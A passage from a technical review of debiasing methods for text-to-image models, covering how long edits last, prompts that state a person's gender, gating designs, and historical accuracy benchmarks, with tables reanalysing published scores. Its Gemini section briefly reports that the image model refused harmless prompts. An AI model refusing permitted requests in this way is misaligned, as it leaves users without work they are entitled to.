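- **Full-size fine-tuning** updated every weight, using 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*.
- **LoRA** learned a low-rank correction from the same pictures.
- **DoRA**, a variant of LoRA, adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. It also used the *Naruto* pictures.
- **DreamBooth** taught the model a particular object or pet from three to five photographs. As the paper describes it, this method learns a new token and freezes everything else.

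None of this training was meant to affect gender. He and colleagues then generated 30 images of each of six professions with each model and used CLIP to classify gender. The table gives their scores.

| Profession | Original | Edited | Edited, then full-size | Edited, then DoRA | Edited, then LoRA | Edited, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
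| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average change from the edited model | – | – | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.057 |

The paper concludes that all four methods degraded the gender edit and that DreamBooth preserved it best. The last row alone doesn't show this, because it averages absolute changes, so a change toward balance counts as much as a change away from it.

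The meaning of the scores is also unclear. The paper defines them as |F − 50| / 50, where F is the percentage of women, so 0 would mean perfect balance. Under that definition, the edited model's average of 0.55 would be a split of about 78/22, and LoRA, with an average of 0.49, would have improved the balance. The drop in the teacher's score under LoRA, from 0.53 to 0.24, would also be an improvement, yet the paper calls it the largest degradation. The paper's discussion makes more sense if the scores are the share of one gender, probably the stereotypical one, with 0.5 as perfect balance.

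On that reading, the average distance from an even split can be calculated for each model, both with the edit and without it.

| Later fine-tuning | Distance without the edit | Distance with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Full-size | 27.3 points | 13.2 points |
| DoRA | 21.3 points | 10.2 points |
| LoRA | 29.3 points | 13.8 points |
| DreamBooth | 28.5 points | 9.7 points |

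He and colleagues report that balance got worse under every fine-tuning method. With each method, though, the edited model was still much closer to balance on average than an unedited model given the same fine-tuning. For some occupations, the edit had little or no effect after fine-tuning. After LoRA, the score for hairdressers was 0.78 with the edit and 0.80 without it.

Chance could account for much of the loss. If each score comes from 30 independent images, two samples from the same balanced model differ by about 10 percentage points on average, close to the 11.5 points measured for three of the methods. Even a perfectly balanced model would average about 7 points from an even split, so the edited model's 4.7 was partly luck, and a second sample would probably have scored worse even without fine-tuning. The real decline is likely to be smaller than the table shows, at least for DoRA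 and DreamBooth.

### Why DreamBooth changed the least

DreamBooth's average change of 0.057 is about what one would expect from the paper's description of the method. If training adds one token and freezes every weight, the edited matrices don't change. A prompt such as "CEO" doesn't contain the new token, so the same starting noise should produce the same image.

That makes the changes under DreamBooth hard to explain. The score for housekeepers moved from 0.58 to 0.74, and training could not have caused this if the weights were frozen. Either the images came from different starting noise, in which case 0.057 measures chance variation, or the training changed more than the token. DreamBooth as originally published fine-tunes the generator's weights.

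Differences in training data also weaken the comparison between methods. DreamBooth used photographs of objects and pets, while the other three methods used drawings of manga characters, most of them people. Training on new pictures of people can change the demographic mix directly, and CLIP may be less reliable at judging gender in an anime style. DreamBooth might have appeared to change the mix more if it had used the same drawings.

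The paper ranks the other three methods with more confidence than the scores support. It describes full-size fine-tuning and DoRA as better than LoRA at removing edits because they modify the original matrices, but all three have the same average change. According to the main text, LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder, but according to the supplement, the text encoder stayed frozen. If the main text is right, neither method modified the matrices that Unified Concept Editing had changed, and any loss of balance came from altered text vectors.

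Fine-tuning also weakened edits with other aims, to varying degrees. He et al. used Unified Concept Editing to remove unsafe content and had people label images from 50 prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2, but the number rose to 11 after LoRA, 8 after full-size fine-tuning and 5 after DoRA. On FLUX.1-schnell, the number fell from 11 to 3 and then rose to 7 after fine-tuning, so the problem isn't confined to models with a U-Net. ReFACT's changes to appearances on Stable Diffusion 1.4 lasted better, and more than 80% were still effective after LoRA.

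### Durability in the four families

The study covers two closed-form editors, so its numbers don't apply directly to any of the four families. The closest case is fine-tuning with the distributional alignment loss, since it also changes the model's response to particular words. Later training on captioned images teaches the model to match those images. If most of the new pictures captioned "doctor" show men, training shifts the output toward men, whatever method produced the earlier balance. A correction trained on 1,000 occupations might resist this better than an edit calculated for 37, but the experiments on Unified Concept Editing didn't test that.

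The order of training matters for LoRA. If a developer adds the debiasing correction B₁A₁ to the weights permanently and then fine-tunes everything, the new training can overwrite it. If the developer keeps it separate and trains a style correction B₂A₂ on the original model, the combined layer computes with

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

If the debiasing parameters are kept in a separate file and left out of later fine-tuning, they stay intact, and the operator can still remove them or change their strength. Their effect may still differ, because other layers now pass on different features. Importance reweighting produces no separate file, so a developer would need to weight the new training images too.

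Inclusive tokens don't change the base model, so later fine-tuning can't erase them, but it can change how the model responds to them. Retraining the text encoder may change what the tokens mean. If only the U-Net changes, the tokens still produce the same text vectors. The closest thing to a test is Zhang and colleagues' use of their tokens with InstructPix2Pix, an image editor fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. The tokens still work in the published examples, but the paper again gives no scores. They also used skin-tone tokens with ControlNet, which adds inputs such as a body pose, but this is weaker evidence of durability because ControlNet keeps the original generator frozen.

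Distribution guidance also leaves the base weights unchanged, but its predictor depends on the h-space features keeping their meaning. If fine-tuning the U-Net shifts those features, the predictor could estimate the batch's demographic mix incorrectly, and guidance could steer the batch away from the target. An operator can check for this by comparing the predictor's output with labels on finished images from the new model. Retraining a predictor or a set of tokens takes minutes, while repeating the alignment-loss training would take hundreds of GPU-hours.

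### Moving to another base model

A correction trained for one base model may not fit another. The LoRA files that Shen and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit only one text encoder, as do ITI-GEN's tokens. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different encoder with longer vectors, so the matrices are the wrong size and the developer has to train again.

Even repeating a method from scratch can give a very different result. Shen and colleagues applied debiasVL to two versions of Stable Diffusion, fitting it with either the occupations from the debiasVL paper or their own larger set. They tested it on their usual 50 occupations. The table gives the gender gaps.

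| Prompt | Model | Unmodified | Fitted on original occupations | Fitted on larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a {occupation}." | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| "A photo of a {occupation}." | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Face template | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Face template | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With the face template, debiasVL reduced the gap on version 2.1 but made nearly every occupation all male or all female on version 1.5. With the shorter prompt, the larger set of occupations increased the skew on 2.1 and reduced it on 1.5. The unmodified models had similar gaps in all four rows, so a developer could not have predicted these reversals from the original skew. A developer who changes the base model or the prompt template would have to measure the output again to detect such reversals.

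## Prompts that already state who is shown

A user who types "a female doctor" has specified the doctor's gender, and a user who names a celebrity has specified nearly all of the person's appearance, so a 50/50 target is wrong for both. The four families apply the target distribution at different points, so their formulas predict different results for "a doctor", "a female doctor" and "Elizabeth Olsen", the American actress.

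### Why ideal weights preserve a stated attribute

Suppose importance reweighting gives each training image a weight w(a) that depends only on the category a of the person shown. Among the images with caption y, the weighted share of women is w(woman) · P(woman | y) divided by the total weight of those images. The share of men has the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio:

P_w(woman | y) / P_w(man | y) = k · P(woman | y) / P(man | y)

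k = w(woman) / w(man)

Reweighting therefore multiplies the odds of a woman by the same constant, k, for every caption. If 10% of the people in a dataset are women and the target is 50%, the weights are 5 for women and 0.556 for men, so k is 9. The table applies this to some invented captions.

| Caption | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | 10% | 50% |
| "A nurse" | 90% | 98.8% |
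| "A female doctor", all captions correct | 100% | 100% |
| "A female doctor", 1% of captions wrong | 99% | 99.9% |
| "A male doctor", 1% of captions wrong | 1% | 8.3% |

If every training image captioned "a female doctor" shows a woman, the share of men for that caption is zero, and it stays zero under any weighting. If some captions are wrong, reweighting makes prompts less reliable only for the group that used to dominate. In this example, weights that favor women make "a female doctor" slightly more reliable and "a male doctor" noticeably less reliable.

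Weights that also depend on the caption avoid making the nurse skew worse, because each caption then has its own k. The prompt "a female doctor" is still safe if its training images are captioned correctly. But if 1% of those images show wrongly captioned men, a 50/50 target for that caption would raise their share to half.

Every photo captioned "Elizabeth Olsen" shows the same woman and gets the same weight, so the weights don't change who appears, though they do change how much her photos count in training. With weights of 5 and 0.556, an actress's photo counts nine times as much as an actor's, and a network with limited capacity might learn the actor's face less well. The derivation ignores limited capacity and assumes exact weights, which classifiers don't provide.

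### Predictions for the other families

The distributional alignment loss changes the model's weights, but it is computed only on images generated from the training prompts. If a developer included "a female doctor" among those prompts with a 50/50 gender target, a batch of 24 images of women would count as severely skewed, and the loss would push ten of the images toward showing men.

Training can still affect a prompt that already states who is shown, even if that prompt is left out of the training set. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues train a LoRA correction on the text encoder, so a layer that receives the vector x returns Wx + BAx. BAx is zero only if x has no component along the 50 directions in A. "A female doctor" shares a word with the training prompts, so its vectors almost certainly change. The vectors for a celebrity's name may change less, but nothing in the loss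 keeps them fixed.

Inclusive tokens leave the base model's weights untouched, but they can contradict the prompt. Zhang and colleagues append the tokens for "woman" to half the prompts and the tokens for "man" to the other half. For "a female doctor", the share of women is then

½ · P(woman | "a female doctor", S_woman) + ½ · P(woman | "a female doctor", S_man)

The share of women is 100% if the word "female" always overrides the tokens, and 50% if the reverse is true. Training doesn't determine which is stronger, because the tokens are learned on neutral prompts such as "a headshot of a person". With "Elizabeth Olsen", half the prompts would specify a male version of her, and skin-tone tokens would specify six different skin tones.

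Distribution guidance also leaves the weights unchanged, and it conflicts most directly with the prompt. For a batch of only women, the predicted share of men is 0, so the chi-square distance from the target that Parihar and colleagues use is (0 − 0.5)² / 0.25 = 1, the maximum for this target. To reduce the distance to zero, guidance would have to turn half the batch into men while the prompt steers every step toward women.

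Guidance barely changes faces that are already clearly female, so most of the risk is in the early steps, when the predictor is still uncertain. A high guidance strength could produce men or androgynous or distorted faces, while a low strength might do little harm. The same applies to a batch of pictures of Elizabeth Olsen.

### Tests of stated gender

The most useful scores come from *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing method. The paper tested seven versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on eight professions, with 1,000 images per profession for neutral prompts. For "a photo of a female {profession}" and "a photo of a male {profession}", it used three runs of 100 images, and CLIP classified the gender. Its own method adds stored vectors to the outputs of the cross-attention layers during generation and leaves the base weights unchanged. The comparison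 also includes TEI, which edits the text vectors without training, and SelfDisc, which steers with learned latent directions.

| Method | Average distance from 50% on neutral prompts | "Female" obeyed | "Male" obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40.3 points | 100% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the alignment loss | 26.4 points | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 40.0 points | 99.0% | 87.3% |
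| SelfDisc | 24.4 points | 99.8% | 64.5% |
| *Fair Diffusion* | 16.7 points | 90.9% | 47.1% |
| TEI | 16.7 points | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| EquiSteer | 5.1 points | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Images from the model fine-tuned by Shen and colleagues usually matched the prompt, but there were clear exceptions. "A male teacher" produced a man 86% of the time, down from 96% in the unmodified model, and "a male pilot" did so 89% of the time, down from 99%. With 300 images per prompt, neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

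These failures are much larger than a constant change in the odds would cause. Fine-tuning raised the share of women among pilots on the neutral prompt from 15% to 26%, which doubles their odds. Doubling the odds of a woman on "a male pilot" would still leave about 98% men. A constant change can't explain the results for teachers at all, because the share of men rose slightly on the neutral prompt but fell on the "male" prompt. The alignment loss seems to have shifted the vectors for specified prompts in ways that training never checked.

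A stronger correction might do more damage. On these prompts, the fine-tuned model was still 26.4 points from an even split, a gap of 0.53. Shen and colleagues reported a gap of 0.23 for their gender model on their own template. The new prompts omit "the face of" and "a person", which may explain part of the difference.

Unified Concept Editing left the average skew on neutral prompts almost unchanged, yet it harmed results for prompts that specify who is shown. With it, "a male nurse" produced a man only 54% of the time.

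Smaller tests of trained models found no failures. *LightFair* reports that its gender-debiased model followed the words "male" and "female" in four prompts with 20 images each, including a fantasy portrait and a picture of a supermodel. The model from Shen and colleagues also had no failures in the 36 paintings of a "woman" mentioned earlier, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. For 20 images without a failure, the limit is about 14%.

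Importance reweighting, inclusive tokens and distribution guidance appear to have no published scores for how well the generator follows prompts that state a person's demographic attributes. Their tests on text-to-image models used prompts such as "nurse", "a headshot of a person" and "a photo of a firefighter", which don't specify the attribute being balanced.

Newer evaluations can miss the problem too. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) lists three aims for its evaluation: balance, preserving attributes that the method doesn't target, and preserving images without people. None of them covers a gender or race stated in the prompt. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) audits the model from Shen and colleagues, but first removes any prompt that reveals the attribute through an explicit word, a pronoun or a gendered name. This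 makes sense for finding hidden skew, but it excludes the prompts that would show whether the model ignores a stated attribute.

All the scores in the table concern gender. They don't show whether the prompt "an Indian engineer" still produces an Indian person after a generator has been balanced by race. The classifiers are also less reliable for race than for gender.

### Likeness of named people

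A gender and race classifier can't show whether a picture still looks like a particular person, because it would give a stranger of the same gender and race the same labels. The main evidence on likeness comes from the celebrity prompts among the 19 user-written prompts that Shen and colleagues used to compare the original and debiased models.

The researchers found that the rapper Juice WRLD and Elizabeth Olsen remained recognisable after debiasing, even though the prompt for Olsen described her as a police officer. One picture of the wrestler John Cena had an unnatural facial texture after debiasing.

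Snoop Dogg seemed less recognisable, but the prompt is a poor test of likeness. It misspells his name as "snoop doog" and describes him as an alien from a Ridley Scott film, so the link between the words and his face may have been weak already. The comparison is also based on the lead author's view of just six pairs of images.

A better test would generate a few hundred pictures for each of many names, both before and after debiasing, and use a face-recognition network to compare them with photographs of the person. It should include less famous people, whose likenesses the model may have learned from fewer photos.

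### Ways to build a gate

A gate determines whether debiasing applies to a given prompt. If the method uses inclusive tokens, distribution guidance or a separately stored LoRA correction, the gate can switch it off, and the output is then exactly the original model's. With a reweighted model, or a LoRA correction merged into the weights, the operator would also need to keep a copy of the original model.

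The simplest way to decide when to intervene is the lookup table in *Fair Diffusion*, which steers the image toward a randomly chosen gender when the prompt contains a listed occupation. Shen and colleagues point out that this can't help with occupations missing from the table. It also triggers on "a male pilot", because "pilot" is in the prompt. In the EquiSteer comparison, that prompt produced a man only 29% of the time. A fair coin toss that always overrode the text would give 50%, so the steering toward women was evidently stronger than the steering toward men. With *Fair Diffusion* on Stable Diffusion 2, images matched "female" about 73% of the time and "male" about 77%, so which gender it fails on more often depends on the model.

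*FairT2I* (2025) uses a language model to read the whole prompt and list the sensitive attributes likely to appear in the image, instead of relying on a fixed list. But a gate also has to check whether the prompt already specifies each attribute. Otherwise, for "a female doctor", the model could correctly list gender as a sensitive attribute and still trigger an unwanted change.

Published results for *FairT2I* don't appear to include error rates for such a decision. There is some evidence that language models misjudge long prompts. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The resulting images were more diverse, but for elaborate prompts they occasionally departed from what the user had asked for.

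EquiSteer's gate ignores the wording and checks how the generator responds to it. At the first denoising step, the program compares the cross-attention output at each image position, o_j, with the stored vector for a category such as "female", s_a:

d_a = max_j ⟨o_j, s_a⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when the output points in the same direction as the stored vector. The threshold for each category is halfway between the average d_a for neutral prompts and the average for prompts that specify the category. The researchers set the gender threshold using prompts about cleaners and counsellors. If d_a exceeds the threshold for any category, the generator runs without steering.

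They also tested the method without its gate. Their scores imply that the generator then followed "male" about 73% of the time and "female" about 89%, assuming the rate stayed above half for every profession. With the gate, both rates exceeded 99%. The gate also improved balance on neutral prompts, from 9.5 points off an even split to 5.1. This is odd, because a gate can only reduce steering. Perhaps steering overshot for some professions, and the images that the gate wrongly skipped brought the average back toward an even split.

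The last option is to build the distinction into training. A developer could add specified prompts and require their images to stay the same:

L = E_neutral[L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face] + E_specified[L_img]

Shen and colleagues already use L_img alone when the detector finds no face, so using it alone for prompts that state who is shown would extend an existing rule. If training changes only the text encoder, it could use less compute by instead penalising any change in the encoder's output for these prompts. Identical text vectors and starting noise give identical images, so this part of the training wouldn't need to generate any. Shen and colleagues don't report testing either version.

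The penalty would have to be strict, because a small change to a prompt's vector can erase its description of who is shown. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that removing gender information can harm a prompt that explicitly requests it. They limit the loss by bounding the change in cosine similarity. But if a prompt's vector has length 1 and its gender component has length 0.3, deleting that component still leaves a similarity of √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 with the original vector. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated image will reflect the word "female" in the prompt.

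### Errors in both directions

A gate can wrongly skip a neutral prompt or wrongly debias a specified one. If it skips a fraction f of the images for a neutral prompt, and the original model draws women with probability p, the share of women becomes

(1 − f) · 0.5 + f · p

With f = 5% and p = 10%, the result is 48%, which few users would notice. If the gate instead misses 5% of images for "a female doctor" and the intervention always overrides the text, 2.5% of the images for that prompt show a man. This hardly changes an average, but each of those images contradicts the user's request.

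Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They report an AUROC of at least 0.988, meaning that in the worst case a randomly chosen specified example scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one 98.8% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 5.5% of each. This is a rough estimate, and attributes with several categories have more thresholds that a neutral prompt can exceed by accident.

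An average error rate also doesn't show which prompts fail every time. The next table lists predictions of how two simple gates would handle gender in three harder prompts.

| Prompt | What the text implies about gender | Lookup table of occupations | Search for "male", "female", "man" and "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A nun" | A woman | Steers half the images toward men if "nun" is listed | Steers half toward men |
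| "A pregnant patient" | Almost always a woman | Leaves the prompt alone, but also leaves "a patient" skewed | Steers half toward men |
| "My brother the nurse" | A man | Steers half toward women | Steers half toward women |

The prompt "a nun" specifies gender without using any of the four words, but leaves race and much of the age range open. If a gate makes a single decision for the whole prompt, the generator will either draw some male nuns or keep its racial skew. The gate needs to decide separately for each attribute, as EquiSteer does when it balances several attributes, with separate thresholds for each.

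A 50/50 gender split would be wrong for almost every user who types "a pregnant patient", even though some trans men and non-binary people become pregnant. The sensible choice is to balance race and leave gender alone, but recognizing this requires general knowledge that a word list lacks.

Adding "brother" to the word list would be enough to identify the gender in "my brother the nurse". Race is harder to handle because the user has a real person in mind but hasn't described him, so any race the generator shows may be wrong. Balancing race across many such requests would at least avoid showing all of these brothers as white.

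A gate that reads the generator's activations has a different weakness. If the model strongly associates nurses with women, the gate might classify the neutral prompt "a nurse" as already specifying "female" and skip the stereotypes that most need correcting. That doesn't seem to have happened often in the EquiSteer tests, where the share of men among generated nurses rose from 0.7% to 43%.

Prompts with several people are harder still. "A doctor and her brother" states both genders, but "a doctor and a male nurse" doesn't state the doctor's. EquiSteer makes one decision for the whole image, so the word "male" can also stop it from balancing the doctor's gender. On prompts with several people or more complex scenes, it reduced the gender skew of SANA, a newer generator, by 48%, compared with 79% on the standard template. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest using the attention maps to locate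 each person and making a separate decision for each, but leave this to future work.

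## Historical subjects and factual context

The prompt "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" implies the subjects' gender and race without naming either, so searching for gendered words isn't enough to identify such prompts. A system needs the information that all 56 signers were white men, and other historical prompts require different knowledge.

Historical prompts are also often for groups, so even a low error rate per person can make many pictures inaccurate. If a generator drew each signer as a man 99% of the time, independently of the others, 33% of its pictures of 40 signers would include at least one woman.

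### Google's Gemini images

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early 2024 and stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had objected to pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to an apparent refusal to draw white people.

Google executive Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for football players may want a variety of people, while those who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical context should get what they asked for.

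Raghavan doesn't name the technique in the post. "Tuned" could refer to changes in the model's weights, instructions the app added to users' prompts, or both. Michigan Public (2024) attributed the problem to "fine-tuning", but that word doesn't appear in the post. The episode is good evidence that a deployed product can apply diversity where it doesn't belong, but it provides no evidence about whether any of the four families would do the same.

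### A target for each kind of prompt

| Kind of prompt | Example | Suitable target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named individual | "George Washington" | That person, every time | Portraits or photographs |
| Documented group | "The signers of the Declaration of Independence" | The recorded membership, in every picture | Historical records |
| Role in a period | "A medieval knight" | An estimate that depends on the region | Historians' estimates |
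| Present-day occupation | "A doctor" | An even split or the workforce's mix | A policy decision or labour statistics |

The target demographic mix can also vary by attribute within the same prompt. The signers of the Declaration of Independence were all white men, but their ages ranged from 26 to 70, so an image showing only old men would also be inaccurate.

For present-day occupations, people disagree about the right target mix. An even split needs no data, doesn't reproduce past discrimination in hiring, and gives users in every country the same mix. However, it can misrepresent who does the job today, which matters to someone illustrating an article about the profession. Workforce statistics would give a more accurate picture, but someone has to choose a country and a year, and the images will repeat any inequality in the statistics. Shen and colleagues let the developer set the target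 because "absolute equality might not always be the ideal outcome", but in each experiment they apply the same target to every prompt.

The historical demographic mix is the obvious target for a documented group, but a loosely defined role may have no records to supply one. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three unmodified models, using prompts that placed 100 ordinary activities, such as listening to music, in ten periods from the 17th century onward. They could find no factual figures for most combinations of activity and period, so they used the language model GPT-4o to estimate the plausible shares of each gender and race.

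De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the estimates against published statistics on education, agriculture and work, and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. Those statistics go back only to the 19th century and are broken down by continent instead of race, so nobody has checked the earlier estimates or the racial ones. They offer the estimates as a reference point, not as a definition of the correct way to show the past. They also warn that accurate pictures of the past can repeat its exclusions, and cite research suggesting that people accept diversity more readily when its context is clear.

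A model without debiasing doesn't necessarily produce historically accurate demographics. FLUX.1 Schnell drew too many men cooking and dining in periods for which GPT-4o estimated mostly women, and too many women in education in the 17th and 18th centuries. White people were generally overrepresented, although other groups rose sharply in some activities, such as farming and religion. A gate that switches debiasing off for historical prompts would leave these errors in place.

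### The DoFaiR benchmark

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much factual accuracy a generator loses when its prompt asks for diversity. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each case names a historical event and a group of participants, and records which races or genders were present and which was dominant.

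For DoFaiR, GPT-4o proposed events and participants for many combinations of period, culture and majority group. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages about the participants, and GPT-4o assigned labels from those passages. Two people checked 130 labelled cases and found about 93% of the labels correct. Because the events come from many cultures, DoFaiR also penalises a model that draws white people at an event in Chinese history.

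To score an image, a program classifies every face with FairFace and calculates:

- **Dominant accuracy**, the share of all seven racial categories that the image correctly shows as dominant or not dominant.
- **Involved accuracy**, the share that it correctly shows as present or absent.
- **Diversity divergence**, the number of categories in the image minus the number in the historical record, divided by seven. Zero is ideal.

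A fourth score, a variant of F1, also measures which groups are present. The table applies the other three formulas to invented pictures of the signers.

| Picture of the signers | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only white people | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mostly white people, some Black and East Asian people | 100% | 71% | +29% |
| Only Black people | 71% | 71% | 0 |

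A picture that shows everyone as the wrong race still scores 71% on both accuracies, because it correctly omits the other five categories. It also gets a perfect divergence score of zero. A dominant accuracy in the seventies is therefore much worse than it sounds, and the divergence means little without the other scores.

Wan and colleagues tested two ways of asking DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for diversity. One adds "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt, and the other applies the Ethical Intervention wording to skin colour and race. The next table gives DALL·E 3's scores on race and those for the researchers' remedy.

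| Prompt | Dominant accuracy | Involved accuracy | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.38% | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.18% | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| Ethical Intervention | 72.15% | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.06% | 69.46% | 14.40% |

Both diversity prompts lowered involved accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The average picture had about three wrong categories out of seven, up from about 2.5. Dominant accuracy fell almost to 71%, the score for a picture that shows a single wrong race, but ties between groups make it impossible to calculate how many pictures were right. Stable Diffusion 2's involved accuracy fell less, from 63.70% to 60.79% or 58.56%, depending on the prompt's wording.

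The classifier probably causes part of the error under the plain prompt. FairFace is 92.8% accurate on white people, so it has about a 53% chance of assigning at least one face in a picture of ten white people to another race. The same classifier scored every version, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the absolute error rates.

The paper's headline figures, a 181.66% increase in divergence and an 11.03% fall in accuracy, are relative changes. The first figure is the average of DALL·E 3's four increases, and gender dominates it because divergence on gender started at only 5.22%. The two increases for race were 50% and 63%. One of the gender rows also has the same four scores for both models, which suggests a copying error, so the results on race are safer to use.

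More diversity didn't always make a picture less accurate. Averaged over the two wordings, the diversity prompts raised the number of racial groups in 54.7% of DALL·E 3's cases on race. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all the cases on race.

### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues first tried having a language model reason step by step before writing the image prompt. Sometimes the model correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event but still generated a plan to include women, because its instructions still called for diversity.

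The proposed remedy, fact-augmented intervention, adds information about the participants to the prompt. The language model either generates this information without retrieval or summarises passages retrieved from Wikipedia. With retrieved facts, DALL·E 3's involved accuracy on race rose by 12 to 13 percentage points, exceeding its plain-prompt score. On gender, it returned to about the plain-prompt level, at 77.50% and 79.25% compared with 78.36%.

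The test favours the remedy because it retrieves passages with the same procedure that produced the benchmark's labels. If Wikipedia lacks information about an event or is misleading, the remedy and the label can both be wrong in the same way, and the test will count the result as correct. Cases labelled by historians would be a better test. The remedy also needs a generator that can follow long instructions. Stable Diffusion 2 failed to produce meaningful images from the longer prompts, so the researchers tested the remedy only on DALL·E 3.

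DoFaiR tested only prompt-based interventions, not reweighted or fine-tuned models, inclusive tokens or distribution guidance. The size of the loss may differ for these methods, because a prompt for "diverse racial groups" directly contradicts the history, while a trained method gives the generator no such instruction.

### The nearest tests of other methods

Shen and colleagues tested celebrities but no documented historical group. Two of their free-form prompts come fairly close to a historical role. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", their model debiased on gender and race reduced the gender gap from 0.80 to 0.23, so the majority gender fell from 90% of the images to about 62%. For "English writer and essayist", the racial gap fell from 0.50, the maximum, to 0.38. The dominant category therefore fell from all of the images to about 82%, assuming the other three were equally common.

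Neither prompt names a period, so a more varied mix may be what the user wants. But the correction affected an oil painting prompt even though the model was trained only on the occupation template, so it could plausibly also affect "an 18th-century philosopher", where the developer might not want it. The researchers also scored "Vintage photo of rancher", from the same test set, against an even split.

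*FairImagen* tests historical prompts, though its method belongs to none of the four families. The method removes gender information from the encoded prompt with a projection learned from example sentences, and leaves the generator unchanged. With this method, Stable Diffusion 3 still produced mostly men for "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", while a baseline that names each gender in an equal share of prompts produced some women.

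The difference may reflect how strongly each method intervenes. On ordinary occupations, the baseline scored 0.732 for gender balance and the projection 0.56, on a scale where 1 is an even split. The three prompts should also have different targets, because every pope and king of France was a man, but some medieval women worked as smiths, so a picture of a female blacksmith isn't necessarily an error. The test covered only gender, and the paper acknowledges that the method may work less well on prompts with strong historical or cultural ties.

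### What constant weights would do

An idealised calculation shows why some methods might harm historical prompts less than others. If ideal weights shift a prompt from 90% men to an even split, they multiply the odds that an image shows a woman by 9, for that prompt and every other. The table compares this result with a method that imposes a 50/50 split on all prompts.

| Men before | Men after multiplying the odds of a woman by 9 | Men after imposing 50/50 |
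|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 67.9% | 50% |
| 99% | 91.7% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

For a prompt that produces 99.9% men, the odds of a woman rise from 0.001 to 0.009, which leaves 99.1% men. The share changes less when the original association is stronger.

This small change has a larger effect in pictures of crowds. If the percentages apply independently to each person shown, weighting raises the chance that a picture of 40 signers includes at least one woman from 4% to 30%.

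The percentages in the first column also describe the model's output, which may differ from the historical record. The signers are famous enough that a model may draw almost only men, but many historical events are less well known. On DoFaiR's gender cases, Stable Diffusion 2 had a dominant accuracy of 84.62% before any intervention. If a group was all male and the model draws it with 90% men, constant weights will turn that output into an even split.

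Real methods needn't follow the calculation, as the fine-tuned model's failures on "a male teacher" showed.

### Setting the target in each family

All four families could use different targets for different prompts, but they fix the target at different times.

| Family | Base model's weights | When the target is set | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance reweighting | Changed | Before training, by caption | Whoever assembles the reference set |
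| Fine-tuning toward a target | Changed | During training, by prompt | The developer who writes the training prompts |
| Inclusive tokens | Untouched | At each request | The operator, or a program that chooses the tokens |
| Distribution guidance | Untouched | For each batch | The operator, or a program that sets the target |

Importance reweighting aims to match the mix of people in each caption's reference images. For historical captions, a developer could keep the training data's mix by giving every image a weight of 1, but would first have to find those captions among hundreds of millions. Correcting the mix instead would require reference images. For subjects before photography, these would be paintings and engravings, which mostly show people who could afford a portrait or whom artists considered important.

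Fine-tuning can use a separate target for each training prompt. If the target for "the signers" is 100% men, every random draw in the alignment loss is "male", so every image gets that target with full confidence. The loss then becomes

L_align = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p⁽ⁱ⁾_male

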